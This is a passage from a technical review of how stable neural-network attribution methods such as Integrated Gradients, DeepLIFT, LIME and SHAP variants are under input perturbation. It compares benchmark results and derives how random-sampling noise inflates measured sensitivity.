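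The full collection of datasets gives the deterministic methods even less support. Sithakoul and colleagues also tested Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding the features in random orders. On neural networks, the plain gradient had the lowest sensitivity on 52% of the datasets, Shapley value sampling on 38%, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP on the remaining 10% combined. These percentages count only first places, so Integrated Gradients may have been close behind on many datasets, but Shapley value sampling, a randomised method, came first far more often.

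### A benchmark with all the methods

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods that includes DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP (which they call Expected Gradients). Their image datasets were ImageNet photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures. For each, they used two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b0) and a vision transformer. They ran parallel tests on three-dimensional medical scans and on point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space.

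They measured stability in six ways. For each measure, they took the median score for each pair of model and dataset, averaged the medians, and ranked the methods. The ranks on image data for the methods discussed here are below, with 1 being the most stable of 17.

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input stability | Relative output stability | Relative representation stability |
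|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The rankings by local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity match the claim, with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT near the top, GradientSHAP in the middle, and LIME almost last. The order reverses under continuity, with LIME ahead of GradientSHAP and both ahead of the two deterministic methods. On the three relative measures, LIME stays at the bottom, but GradientSHAP moves from the middle to first place.

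A likely reason for GradientSHAP's jump is that the relative measures divide by the attribution scores, so near-zero scores inflate them. Klein and colleagues also ranked the methods by sparseness, which is higher for maps that concentrate their scores on a few pixels and leave the rest near zero. DeepLIFT came 2nd on sparseness but 13th on relative input stability, and Integrated Gradients came 3rd and 11th. The plain gradient came 13th on sparseness and 3rd on stability, and GradientSHAP came last and 1st. GradientSHAP may therefore rank first on stability more because it has few near-zero scores than because its scores change little when the input changes. This does not explain LIME's result, since LIME is only moderately sparse and still comes last on relative input stability.

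LATEC's three kinds of data and six measures give 18 rankings. Integrated Gradients ranks above LIME in 16 of them and DeepLIFT ranks above LIME in 15, but each ranks above GradientSHAP in only 8. Integrated Gradients also ranks above DeepLIFT in 16. LATEC therefore supports quite strongly the claim that the two methods often vary less than LIME, but it hardly supports the same claim about GradientSHAP unless there is a reason to prefer max-sensitivity or the Lipschitz estimate.

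Klein and colleagues also tested whether the six measures agree on a method's rank more than random ranks would. The measures did so in all nine pairings of model and image dataset for KernelSHAP, five for LIME, one for Integrated Gradients and none for DeepLIFT. A study that reports only one stability measure can therefore rank DeepLIFT almost anywhere, depending on the measure it uses.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the methods are. A method in 16th place may be far behind the one in 2nd or only a little behind it, and the Diamonds results show that a complete ranking can be based on tiny differences. Rankings can also depend on each method's settings. Klein and colleagues tuned each method by eye for each dataset, and they warn that on images and scans the performance of LIME and KernelSHAP depends strongly on how the user groups pixels into features.

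### Conflicting results for LIME in 2026

Two studies from spring 2026 compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on ImageNet photographs and reached opposite conclusions. Both included ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

In April, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published stability scores for four methods, averaged over four models and five kinds of perturbation. Each score is the unweighted average of structural similarity, rescaled rank correlation and top-100 overlap, and higher scores mean more stable attributions. The fourth method, Grad-CAM, builds a coarse map, often only 7 by 7 cells, from a late layer of the network and enlarges it to the size of the image.

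| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.722 | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.717 | 0.540 | 0.494 | 0.368 |
| COCO | 0.671 | 0.444 | 0.426 | 0.320 |

The order is the same on all three datasets, and it matches the claim. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the ImageNet tests used the models for the task they were trained for. For CIFAR-10, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged 32-by-32-pixel images to 224 by 224 and kept the original 1,000 ImageNet classes. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they replaced the final layer with one for 80 classes and did no fine-tuning.

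Few perturbed images kept their predicted class. Apart from noise, only 15-degree rotations preserved it in a sizable share of cases, 30.9% on average, compared with about 1% for brightening and heavy JPEG compression. As a result, nearly all the images that passed the filter on CIFAR-10 and COCO were rotated or had added noise. The reported counts also seem inconsistent. The paper reports at least 553 surviving image pairs in every condition, but the highest survival rate for sideways shifts was 0.6%, which is only 240 pairs even on ImageNet, the largest dataset with 40,000 images.

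These perturbations are also much larger than the slight input changes used to define input sensitivity. After rotating an image, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the two attribution maps pixel by pixel, although the objects have moved. This lowers a method's score even if its attributions move exactly with the object.

The gap between Integrated Gradients and LIME comes almost entirely from structural similarity, which accounts for 0.121 of the 0.125 difference in total score on ImageNet. Rank correlation adds 0.007, and top-100 overlap subtracts 0.004 because LIME scores slightly higher on it, as it does on all three datasets. Without the rescaling, the rank correlations are 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for LIME, so the pixel rankings changed substantially for both methods.

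Structural similarity may favour pixel-level maps for reasons unrelated to stability. A map from Integrated Gradients typically has a few extreme scores and a great many small ones. Once the software stretches the map to run from 0 to 1, the small scores bunch together at nearly the same shade of grey. Consider a window in which the scores of both maps have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.01, but are otherwise unrelated. The constant $b$ in the formula is 0.0009, so the similarity is

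$$\frac{0 + 0.0009}{0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0009} = 0.82$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the same calculation gives 0.04. LIME gives whole patches clearly different scores, so the scores within a window can vary much more where patches meet, and a change there lowers its structural similarity more. This would explain how Integrated Gradients can have a structural similarity of 0.71 but a rank correlation of only 0.21.

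The same study's comparison of Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP is cleaner because both methods used a single baseline of zeros. Any gap between them should therefore come mainly from GradientSHAP's random draws. The gap was 0.028 on ImageNet, 0.046 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on COCO, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar consider negligible. They used the Captum library, which takes five draws by default, but do not state how many they took.

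A month later, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reported the reverse order for LIME. The paper introduces new attribution methods and tests the older ones for comparison. It measured max-sensitivity on 200 ImageNet photographs, using 50 copies of each with uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 added to every value. It took the absolute value of each score, divided each map by its largest score, and expressed the change as a fraction of the original map's length. A lower max-sensitivity means a more stable method.

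| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.641 | 0.735 | 0.597 |
| LIME | 0.848 | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.994 | 0.924 | 0.897 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.132 | 1.203 | 1.090 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.193 | 1.273 | not tested |
| Plain gradient | 1.212 | 1.448 | 1.290 |

On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the 95% confidence intervals for LIME and KernelSHAP lie entirely below those for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The closest pair is on VGG-16, where the interval runs from 0.955 to 1.035 for KernelSHAP and from 1.089 to 1.179 for Integrated Gradients. Every method was tested on the same noisy images, so an unlucky set of perturbations cannot explain the difference. DeepLIFT is again a little worse than Integrated Gradients, though here their intervals overlap.

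The result also holds for the average change, not only the largest of 50. On VGG-16, the average change was 0.621 for LIME, 0.736 for KernelSHAP, 0.917 for Integrated Gradients and 0.948 for DeepLIFT. Replacing a map with all zeros would count as a change of exactly 1, so at this noise level the typical change in an Integrated Gradients map was nearly as large as the map itself. Using more integration steps does not seem to help much, since going from 50 to 100 steps on ResNet-50 lowered the max-sensitivity only from 1.207 to 1.203.

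LIME and KernelSHAP had ample samples for scoring about 80 superpixels per image. LIME used 1,000 random masks, more than 12 for every number it had to estimate, and KernelSHAP used about 2,200. The study did not include GradientSHAP, so its results contradict the claim only for LIME.

The choice between structural similarity and max-sensitivity cannot fully explain the conflict, because LATEC also used max-sensitivity and ranked Integrated Gradients first and LIME 16th. Perturbation size is a plausible cause. When the input changes very little, a deterministic attribution may hardly change, while a randomised one still varies between runs if it draws new samples each time. Noise of up to 0.2 per value, ten times Captum's default, changes pixel-level maps so much that LIME's small variation between seeds matters much less. The sampling budget and the choice of superpixels could have similar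 effects. None of these studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is impossible to tell from the published scores alone which factor reverses the order.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

If Integrated Gradients is stable because it averages the gradient along a path, it should be less sensitive than the plain gradient, and on ImageNet photographs it usually is. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a workshop paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, provides further evidence. It compares 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, but does not include DeepLIFT, LIME or the SHAP methods. CLIP, in the last row, is a model trained to match images with text, and the study used only the part that processes images.

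| Model | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.477 | 0.350 | 0.773 | 0.196 |
| ViT-Base | 0.336 | 0.256 | 0.897 | 0.152 |
| CLIP | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.814 | 0.204 |

Integrated Gradients has the lower sensitivity on all three models, although on CLIP the difference is slight. In the same study, however, Integrated Gradients with ResNet-50 was more sensitive than the plain gradient on 9 of 10 datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. Some of the gaps were large, such as 0.530 against 0.299 on retina photographs and 0.462 against 0.276 on breast ultrasound. Others were trivial, such as 0.440 against 0.434 on one set of abdominal scans. The retina figures deserve less weight because the model assigned almost every image to a single class, but averaging along the path also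 failed to reduce sensitivity on 8 of the other 9 datasets. The plain gradient also did best on the Diamonds data.

The results for SmoothGrad are harder to reconcile. On ResNet-50, *Playing the Network Backward* reports about half the sensitivity of the plain gradient, while the workshop paper reports 1.6 times the plain gradient's sensitivity. The workshop study averaged 25 noisy copies and the other study 50, but for the extra seed noise to explain the disagreement, it would have to affect SmoothGrad severely and have little effect on the workshop study's last method. That method averages Integrated Gradients over only 5 noisy copies, yet it is less sensitive than Integrated Gradients alone. SmoothGrad's ranking also changes with the data. On three of the ten medical datasets it was much less sensitive than the plain gradient, for example 0.102 against 0.220 on retinal cross-sections.

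One result in the workshop study is a reason for caution about all of its sensitivity figures. Occlusion covers one 10-by-10 square at a time and records the change in the prediction, so its scores should shift at least a little whenever the model's outputs do. Yet its sensitivity on ResNet-50 is 0.000, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over 5,000 photographs. On ViT-Base, it is 0.467.

### The studies side by side

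The table lists each study's methods from most to least stable and omits methods that are not relevant to the claim. The last two columns concern random sampling, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Study | Data and models | Measure | Order, most stable first | Sampling budget | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) | MNIST | Local Lipschitz estimate | Gradient methods, then perturbation methods, with LIME last | – | – |
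| Yeh and colleagues (2019) | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Max-sensitivity, radius 0.1 | KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients | – | – |
| Sithakoul and colleagues (2024) | Diamonds (tabular), neural network | Sensitivity | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, LIME | – | Average of five seeds |
| Klein and colleagues (2024) | Three image datasets, three models each | Max-sensitivity, by rank | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, plain gradient, LIME, KernelSHAP | Tuned for each dataset | – |
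| Klein and colleagues (2024) | The same | Relative input stability, by rank | GradientSHAP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, LIME | Tuned for each dataset | – |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, COCO; four models | Average of structural similarity, rank correlation and top-100 overlap | Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LIME | – | – |
| *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) | ImageNet; VGG-16 and ResNet-50 | Max-sensitivity, noise up to 0.2 | LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, plain gradient | LIME 1,000 masks, KernelSHAP about 2,200 | Input noise fixed for each image |
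| *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) | ImageNet; ViT-B/16 | The same | KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradient | The same | The same |
| *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) | ImageNet; ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP | Sensitivity | Integrated Gradients, plain gradient, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad 25 copies | – |

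## How random sampling inflates measured sensitivity

Sensitivity tests compare a method's attributions for the original input with its attributions for a perturbed one. LIME and GradientSHAP use random sampling, so their attributions can also differ between the two runs because of seed noise, and this noise adds to their measured sensitivity. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients have no seed noise, which gives them an advantage in these tests.

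### Two parts of a measured change

Suppose a method averages $n$ independent random draws, where $n$ is its sampling budget. One run returns the attribution $\hat\Phi(x)$, which estimates the target attribution $\Phi(x)$. If the method is unbiased, meaning that its runs average out to the target, the error $e(x) = \hat\Phi(x) - \Phi(x)$ has mean zero and expected squared length $V(x)/n$, where $V(x)$ is the variance of a single draw, summed over the features.

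Now run the method on a second input $y$ with fresh draws. The measured change is

$$\hat\Phi(y) - \hat\Phi(x) = \big[\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\big] + \big[e(y) - e(x)\big]$$

Squaring this and taking the average removes every product of two different terms, because the errors are independent and have mean zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\Phi(y) - \hat\Phi(x)\|^2 = \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|^2 + \frac{V(x) + V(y)}{n}$$

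The first part is the real change in the target attribution, and the second is seed noise. As $y$ approaches $x$, the first part shrinks to zero if the target is continuous, but the second approaches $2V(x)/n$, the expected squared difference between two runs on $x$ itself. Making the perturbation smaller therefore doesn't remove the noise.

Sampling noise inflates the local Lipschitz estimate most, because this metric divides the change in attribution by the distance the input moved. At a small distance $\delta$, seed noise alone contributes about $\sqrt{2V(x)/n}\,/\,\delta$ to the typical ratio, and this contribution doubles whenever $\delta$ halves. A randomised method with fresh draws can therefore have an unbounded Lipschitz estimate even if its target attribution is smooth. Noise also inflates max-sensitivity, which doesn't divide by distance but takes the largest change over many perturbations,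 so each new perturbation is another chance of a large random change.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a regression instead of taking a plain average, so they may be slightly biased when the number of samples $n$ is small. The same split still holds if we replace the target with the method's average output at that $n$, although the noise may not shrink exactly in proportion to $1/n$.

### GradientSHAP in the running example

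For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0 and no added noise, each GradientSHAP draw is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so the mean is 1 and the variance is 1. With Captum's default of 5 draws, the standard deviation of the score is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The only possible scores are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and one run in 16 returns either 0 or 2.

Two runs at $x = 2$ differ by $\sqrt{2/5} \approx 0.63$ (root mean square). At $x = 2.02$ the variance of a draw is 1.02, so a run there differs from a run at $x = 2$ by $\sqrt{2.02/5} \approx 0.64$. The target is exactly 1 at both points, so this difference is sampling noise, though it could easily be mistaken for sensitivity to the input. Integrated Gradients also gives 1 at both points, and a 20-step approximation of its integral changes by less than 0.01, from 0.900 to 0.909.

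Taking the maximum over several perturbations makes this worse. For perturbations of up to 0.02 around $x = 2$, the true max-sensitivity is 0. If GradientSHAP takes 5 fresh draws for every attribution, the largest change averages about 0.5 with one perturbation, 1.0 with Captum's default of 10, 1.3 with the 50 that Yeh and colleagues used, and 1.4 with Quantus's default of 200. Testing more perturbations therefore moves the estimate further from the true value here, although it normally brings the estimate closer.

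In Captum's source code, `sensitivity_max` explains the original input once and compares every perturbed copy with that single result, so one unlucky run on the original affects all 10 comparisons. It also divides each difference by the length of that result, so if the original run happens to return 0.4 instead of 1, every difference becomes 2.5 times as large. In this example, the division raises the average result from 1.0 to about 1.3.

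### A local linear fit

LIME estimates slopes from model outputs, so its noise has a different source. A simplified version with one feature draws $n$ points from a normal distribution centered at $x$ with standard deviation 0.5, runs the model on each, and fits a straight line to the outputs. The score is the slope of that line.

With unlimited points, the slope equals the average gradient over the distribution. In the running example, this average is the probability that a point falls below the kink at 1. That probability is 0.508 at $x = 0.99$ and 0.492 at $x = 1.01$, so this limiting slope changes by about 0.016.

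With a limited number of points, the slope depends on where they happen to fall, because the function bends and no straight line fits it exactly. The usual large-sample formula for the variance of a regression slope is

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z - x)^2\, r(z)^2\big]}{n\,\sigma^4}$$

where $z$ is a random point, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the points, and $r(z)$ is the vertical gap between the function and the best line. Near the kink this comes to about $0.27/n$. With 50 points the standard deviation is 0.074, and two runs differ by about 0.10, more than six times the real change. Seed noise makes up 98% of the expected squared change between the two inputs. It would take about 2,100 points just to make the noise as small as the real change.

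The table shows the root-mean-square difference between two runs on the same input at several budgets.

| Draws per attribution | GradientSHAP at $x = 2$ | Linear fit near $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | – |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Default budgets are often near the top of this table. Captum's documentation lists a default of 25 samples for *KernelShap* and 50 for LIME, although the LIME code uses 25. An image with 80 superpixels needs 80 coefficients, so 25 masks give the regression fewer equations than unknowns. A benchmark run with these defaults measures the effect of the sampling budget as much as that of the method.

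The number of features also affects sampling noise. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes a 2021 result by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues about C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data. If C-LIME and SmoothGrad draw from the same normal distribution, they have the same expected attribution. Their noise can still be very different, because each backward pass in SmoothGrad returns the slope for every feature, while each forward pass in C-LIME returns a single number that depends on all the features.

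With one feature, as above, the linear fit and SmoothGrad are almost equally noisy. Suppose instead that a model adds up 50 copies of the running example, each with its own feature close to the kink. When the regression estimates any one slope, the bends in the other 49 features act as noise. For the same large number of draws, the variance of each slope is about 19 times higher for the linear fit than for SmoothGrad.

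### Measurements of seed noise

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran LIME with five random seeds on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using 50 superpixels per image, and compared the map from the first seed with the other four. The similarity scores were well below 1, though one measure, which compares the edges in the two maps, stayed high. They attribute this to the superpixels, whose outlines are the same in every run. A similarity score can therefore be high when only the outlines agree.

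They also found that such differences hardly show in average accuracy scores. On one test, changing the number of superpixels caused 130 times as much variation in the average score as changing the seed. Seed noise can still be large for a single photograph, because averaging over 1,735 images shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 42. Changing the number of superpixels can shift the scores for all the images in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared shift.

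The key early work on KernelSHAP is *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020). Covert and Lee explained a single prediction of a census income model 250 times and found that almost all of the error was variance rather than bias. They also derived an unbiased version whose variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, but they recommend the original because it was less noisy with the same number of samples. The decomposition above treats the average of many runs as the target, which seems to be a safe approximation for KernelSHAP because bias contributed so little of the error.

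The most careful comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP comes from Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for 120 people. Rerunning each method with a new seed, and changing nothing else, gave the following:

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
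| Random samples per attribution | 1,500 masks | 5,000 perturbed inputs |
| Median change in the score for age, as a share of all scores | 0.09% | 0.44% |
| Median rank correlation between two runs | 0.997 | 0.944 |

LIME was about five times noisier than KernelSHAP, but KernelSHAP used 12 times as many model evaluations. It averaged each mask over 40 background rows, so one attribution took about 60,000 evaluations. If LIME's noise falls with the square root of the number of evaluations, giving it as many as KernelSHAP would reduce the gap from a factor of 5 to about 1.5. Both methods were also quite stable in absolute terms. With these numbers of evaluations, seed noise would spoil a test with tiny perturbations, but it would rarely change which three features rank highest.

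Conti, Parafita and Brando reran the methods more often in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, explaining 50 rows from each of four tabular datasets 50 times. They gave LIME and SHAP the same background data and number of samples. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. They also counted how many of the top features had a reliable order, meaning that the scores of neighbouring features overlapped little between runs. For random forests, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's on 74% to 100% of rows, depending on the dataset, while LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's on 0% to 36%. The count is only an indirect measure of noise because it also depends on how far apart the features' true scores are.

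In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found widespread disagreement between SHAP runs with different seeds on tabular data, in contrast to the results above. They drew a new sample of 100 background rows for each run, which changes the values that stand in for absent features. In their opening example, a model denies a loan with high confidence. One run gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while another run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

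That example is presumably one of the more dramatic cases, but Hwang and colleagues found substantial disagreement across several datasets, models and sampling strategies, even for high-confidence predictions. Runs often looked similar by Euclidean distance when the order of their top features had changed. Sampling the background therefore appears to be a major source of seed noise for SHAP, and a test that keeps the background fixed will miss it.

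### Does sampling cost GradientSHAP much stability?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar think that it does not. In their tests, GradientSHAP scored at most 0.046 lower than Integrated Gradients with the same baseline.

This is reasonable evidence about large perturbations such as rotations, but not about small ones. In the decomposition, the squares of the real change and the seed noise add up, so the noise matters little only when the real change is much larger. Suppose the noise between two runs is 0.3 times the length of the attribution. If the perturbation really changes the attribution by 1 times its length, the expected total is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.04$, an increase of 4%. If the real change is 0.05, the total is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.30$, about six times the real change.

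Their perturbations were of the first kind. Even for Integrated Gradients, which has no seed noise, the pixel rankings before and after perturbation correlated at only about 0.2, so noise could not have lowered stability much further. Their score combines similarity measures instead of squared distances, so the formula applies only loosely, but the same masking should occur. Running GradientSHAP twice on the same unperturbed photographs and scoring the pairs of maps in the same way would directly measure the effect of sampling.

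The same reasoning supports perturbation size as an explanation for the conflicting results for LIME.

### Reducing the noise

Drawing more samples reduces the noise, but a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many draws. A sensitivity test repeats those draws for every perturbation. With 5,000 masks per attribution, LIME needs 255,000 forward passes to explain one image and 50 perturbed copies of it. SHAP can be slow even without perturbations. One configuration that Hwang and colleagues tested took about 24 hours on a GPU to explain 9,000 rows once.

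Better sampling can make the estimates more precise without more model evaluations. Covert and Lee pair each KernelSHAP mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask drops, so their errors partly cancel. They prove that pairing makes their unbiased version of KernelSHAP more precise for the same number of model evaluations if the model's outputs on the masks satisfy a condition that may not always hold. In their experiments, pairing also reduced the variance of the original version. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing benefits KernelSHAP and obtained very accurate estimates from 256 samples in one example.

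GradientSHAP could use the same trick by pairing each position $\alpha$ on the path with $1 - \alpha$. In the running example at $x = 2$, one of the two lands on the rising half and the other on the flat half, so every pair averages exactly 1. The cancellation is exact only because the kink is halfway along the path.

#### Shared random draws

Someone who only wants to know how the attribution responds to the input can use the same random draws for both inputs. The errors are then no longer independent, and the noise term becomes

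$$\frac{V(x) + V(y) - 2\,C(x, y)}{n}$$

where $C(x, y)$ is the covariance between a draw's result at $x$ and the same draw's result at $y$, added up over the features. If the two inputs are close and each draw gives nearly the same result for both, almost all the noise cancels.

For the linear fit, keeping the 50 random points at the same positions relative to $x$, instead of drawing them separately, reduces the standard deviation of the estimated change between 0.99 and 1.01 from 0.10 to about 0.002. The real change of 0.016 is then easy to see.

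GradientSHAP benefits less than LIME from reusing the same random samples. With the same 5 positions on the path, the root-mean-square difference between its scores at $x = 2$ and $x = 2.02$ falls from 0.64 to 0.06. For about 95% of seeds, no perturbation of up to 0.02 changes the score by more than 0.02. For the other 5%, one of the positions lies so close to the kink that a small perturbation moves it across, and the score jumps by about 0.4. These jumps occur because GradientSHAP samples the gradient of a ReLU network, which is discontinuous, while LIME samples the output, which is continuous.

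Patel's results on real data show the benefit of reusing a seed. Besides rerunning the methods, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age group and compared the attributions before and after at the same seed. With ten equally wide groups, this changed LIME's score for age by only 6% as much as changing the seed did. Using different seeds for the comparison would have hidden that effect. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, apply the idea to the background data. They use the same masker, the component that fills in absent features, for each row and its nearest counterfactuals.

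Using the same random draws for both inputs makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't make either attribution more accurate. If an unlucky seed gives GradientSHAP a score of 0.4 at $x = 2$, it will also give about 0.4 at $x = 2.02$, and both are far from the correct value of 1. A loan applicant who gets a single explanation still gets all the noise from the seed, even if researchers shared draws in their tests.

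Sharing random draws between the original and perturbed inputs is also easy to get wrong in software. Setting one seed at the start of a test makes the whole test repeatable, but the inputs still get different draws. In Captum, GradientSHAP uses NumPy's random generator to draw its positions on the path, while LIME uses PyTorch's to draw its masks, so resetting the wrong one has no effect. `sensitivity_max` also passes the perturbed copies to the method as a batch, and GradientSHAP gives each copy its own positions. To share draws, the user has to explain the inputs one at a time and reset the generators before each. Hwang and colleagues report that in their setting, the seed for KernelSHAP's masks had no effect when the method sampled only some of them.

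#### Stabilised and deterministic versions

S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang proposed in 2021, decides how many perturbations to draw as it runs. LIME selects features one at a time, and small differences between samples can change which feature it picks. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than sampling error would explain, and draws more perturbations if it is not. This makes runs agree on the selected features, but can require a very large number of perturbations when two features are nearly tied. S-LIME reduces only sampling error, so it cannot help if the attribution being estimated changes quickly with the input.

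DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2019) uses no random perturbations, so repeated runs agree exactly. It divides the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the input, and fits the linear model to the rows in that cluster. The method needs the training data, and its input sensitivity can still be high because the attribution can jump when a slightly different input falls into another cluster.

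Other methods have simpler deterministic versions. With Patel's 12 features, KernelSHAP could evaluate all 4,096 masks, less than three times the number Patel sampled. Integrated Gradients is the deterministic version of GradientSHAP with a single baseline.

Fixing the background data also makes SHAP more repeatable, but the choice of background partly determines the values SHAP is meant to estimate. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the data with K-means clustering reduced the variation between runs, but the attributions could be far from those based on the full training data.

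### Separating seed noise from real sensitivity

The decomposition leads to a practical test, which works for any randomised method.

1. Fix everything that is not supposed to vary: the class to explain, the baseline or background data, and the superpixels. If the software recomputes the superpixels for every perturbed image, the same mask will cover different regions. If users will normally redraw the background, treat it as part of the random draws instead.

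2. Run the method on the original input with several seeds, and compute the distance between each pair of runs. This gives the seed-noise floor, in the same units as the sensitivity measure. Patel recommends reporting such a floor alongside any claim that a change in the data pipeline destabilises explanations.

3. For each perturbed input $y$ and each of $R$ seeds, compute the difference $D_r = \hat\Phi_r(y) - \hat\Phi_r(x)$, using the same draws for both inputs if the software allows it. Then average the dot products between differences from different seeds:

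$$\frac{1}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r \neq s} D_r \cdot D_s$$

If the method is unbiased, this averages to $\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|^2$, the squared change in the target. The errors in $D_r$ and $D_s$ come from different seeds, so they cancel on average. An individual estimate can be negative when the real change is small, so it is best to average over many inputs before taking a square root.

4. To estimate a maximum, find the perturbation with the largest change and then measure that perturbation again with new seeds. The first measurement is too high on average because the search favours unlucky draws. The second measurement doesn't have this problem.

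5. As a check, repeat the test with four times the budget and separate draws for each input. If $T(n)$ is the average squared change with $n$ draws, seed noise should fall to a quarter while the real change stays the same, so the squared real change is approximately

$$\frac{4\,T(4n) - T(n)}{3}$$

For GradientSHAP between $x = 2$ and $x = 2.02$, $T(5)$ is 0.404 and $T(20)$ is 0.101, so the formula gives 0. For the linear fit between 0.99 and 1.01, $T(50)$ is 0.01116 and $T(200)$ is 0.00298, so the formula gives 0.00025. The square root of 0.00025 is 0.016, which is the real change.

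These calculations should use the raw scores. Scaling each run to length 1 before averaging introduces a bias, because a noisy run's length reflects its noise as well as its target. If methods have scores on different scales, we can compare them by dividing each method's final result by the length of its average attribution over all seeds. Published results should also state the number of samples, because with separate draws the same method can look stable at 5,000 samples and very unstable at 25.

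## How Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT average over changes in the gradient

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT usually vary less than the plain gradient on ImageNet photographs, even though all three are deterministic. The absence of seed noise therefore cannot explain all of their stability. The rest comes from using the average slope between the baseline and the input instead of the slope at the input alone.

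The running example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0, shows the effect as $x$ passes the kink at 1.

| $x$ | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a single feature, this result follows from completeness, because the score must equal $f(x) - f(0)$ and the model's output is continuous even where its slope jumps. With many features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the stability of each score depends on how the method averages over changes in the gradient.

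### The derivative of Integrated Gradients

Moving the input by a small amount moves the point at position $\alpha$ on the path by $\alpha$ times that amount. The end of the path moves the full distance and the baseline stays where it is. Differentiating the formula for Integrated Gradients with the product rule and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_j} = \delta_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \;+\; (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

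where all derivatives of $f$ are taken at $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The left-hand integral, the slope term, is the average gradient along the path. The other, the curvature term, averages the second derivative, which is how fast the gradient itself changes, and gives less weight to points near the baseline.

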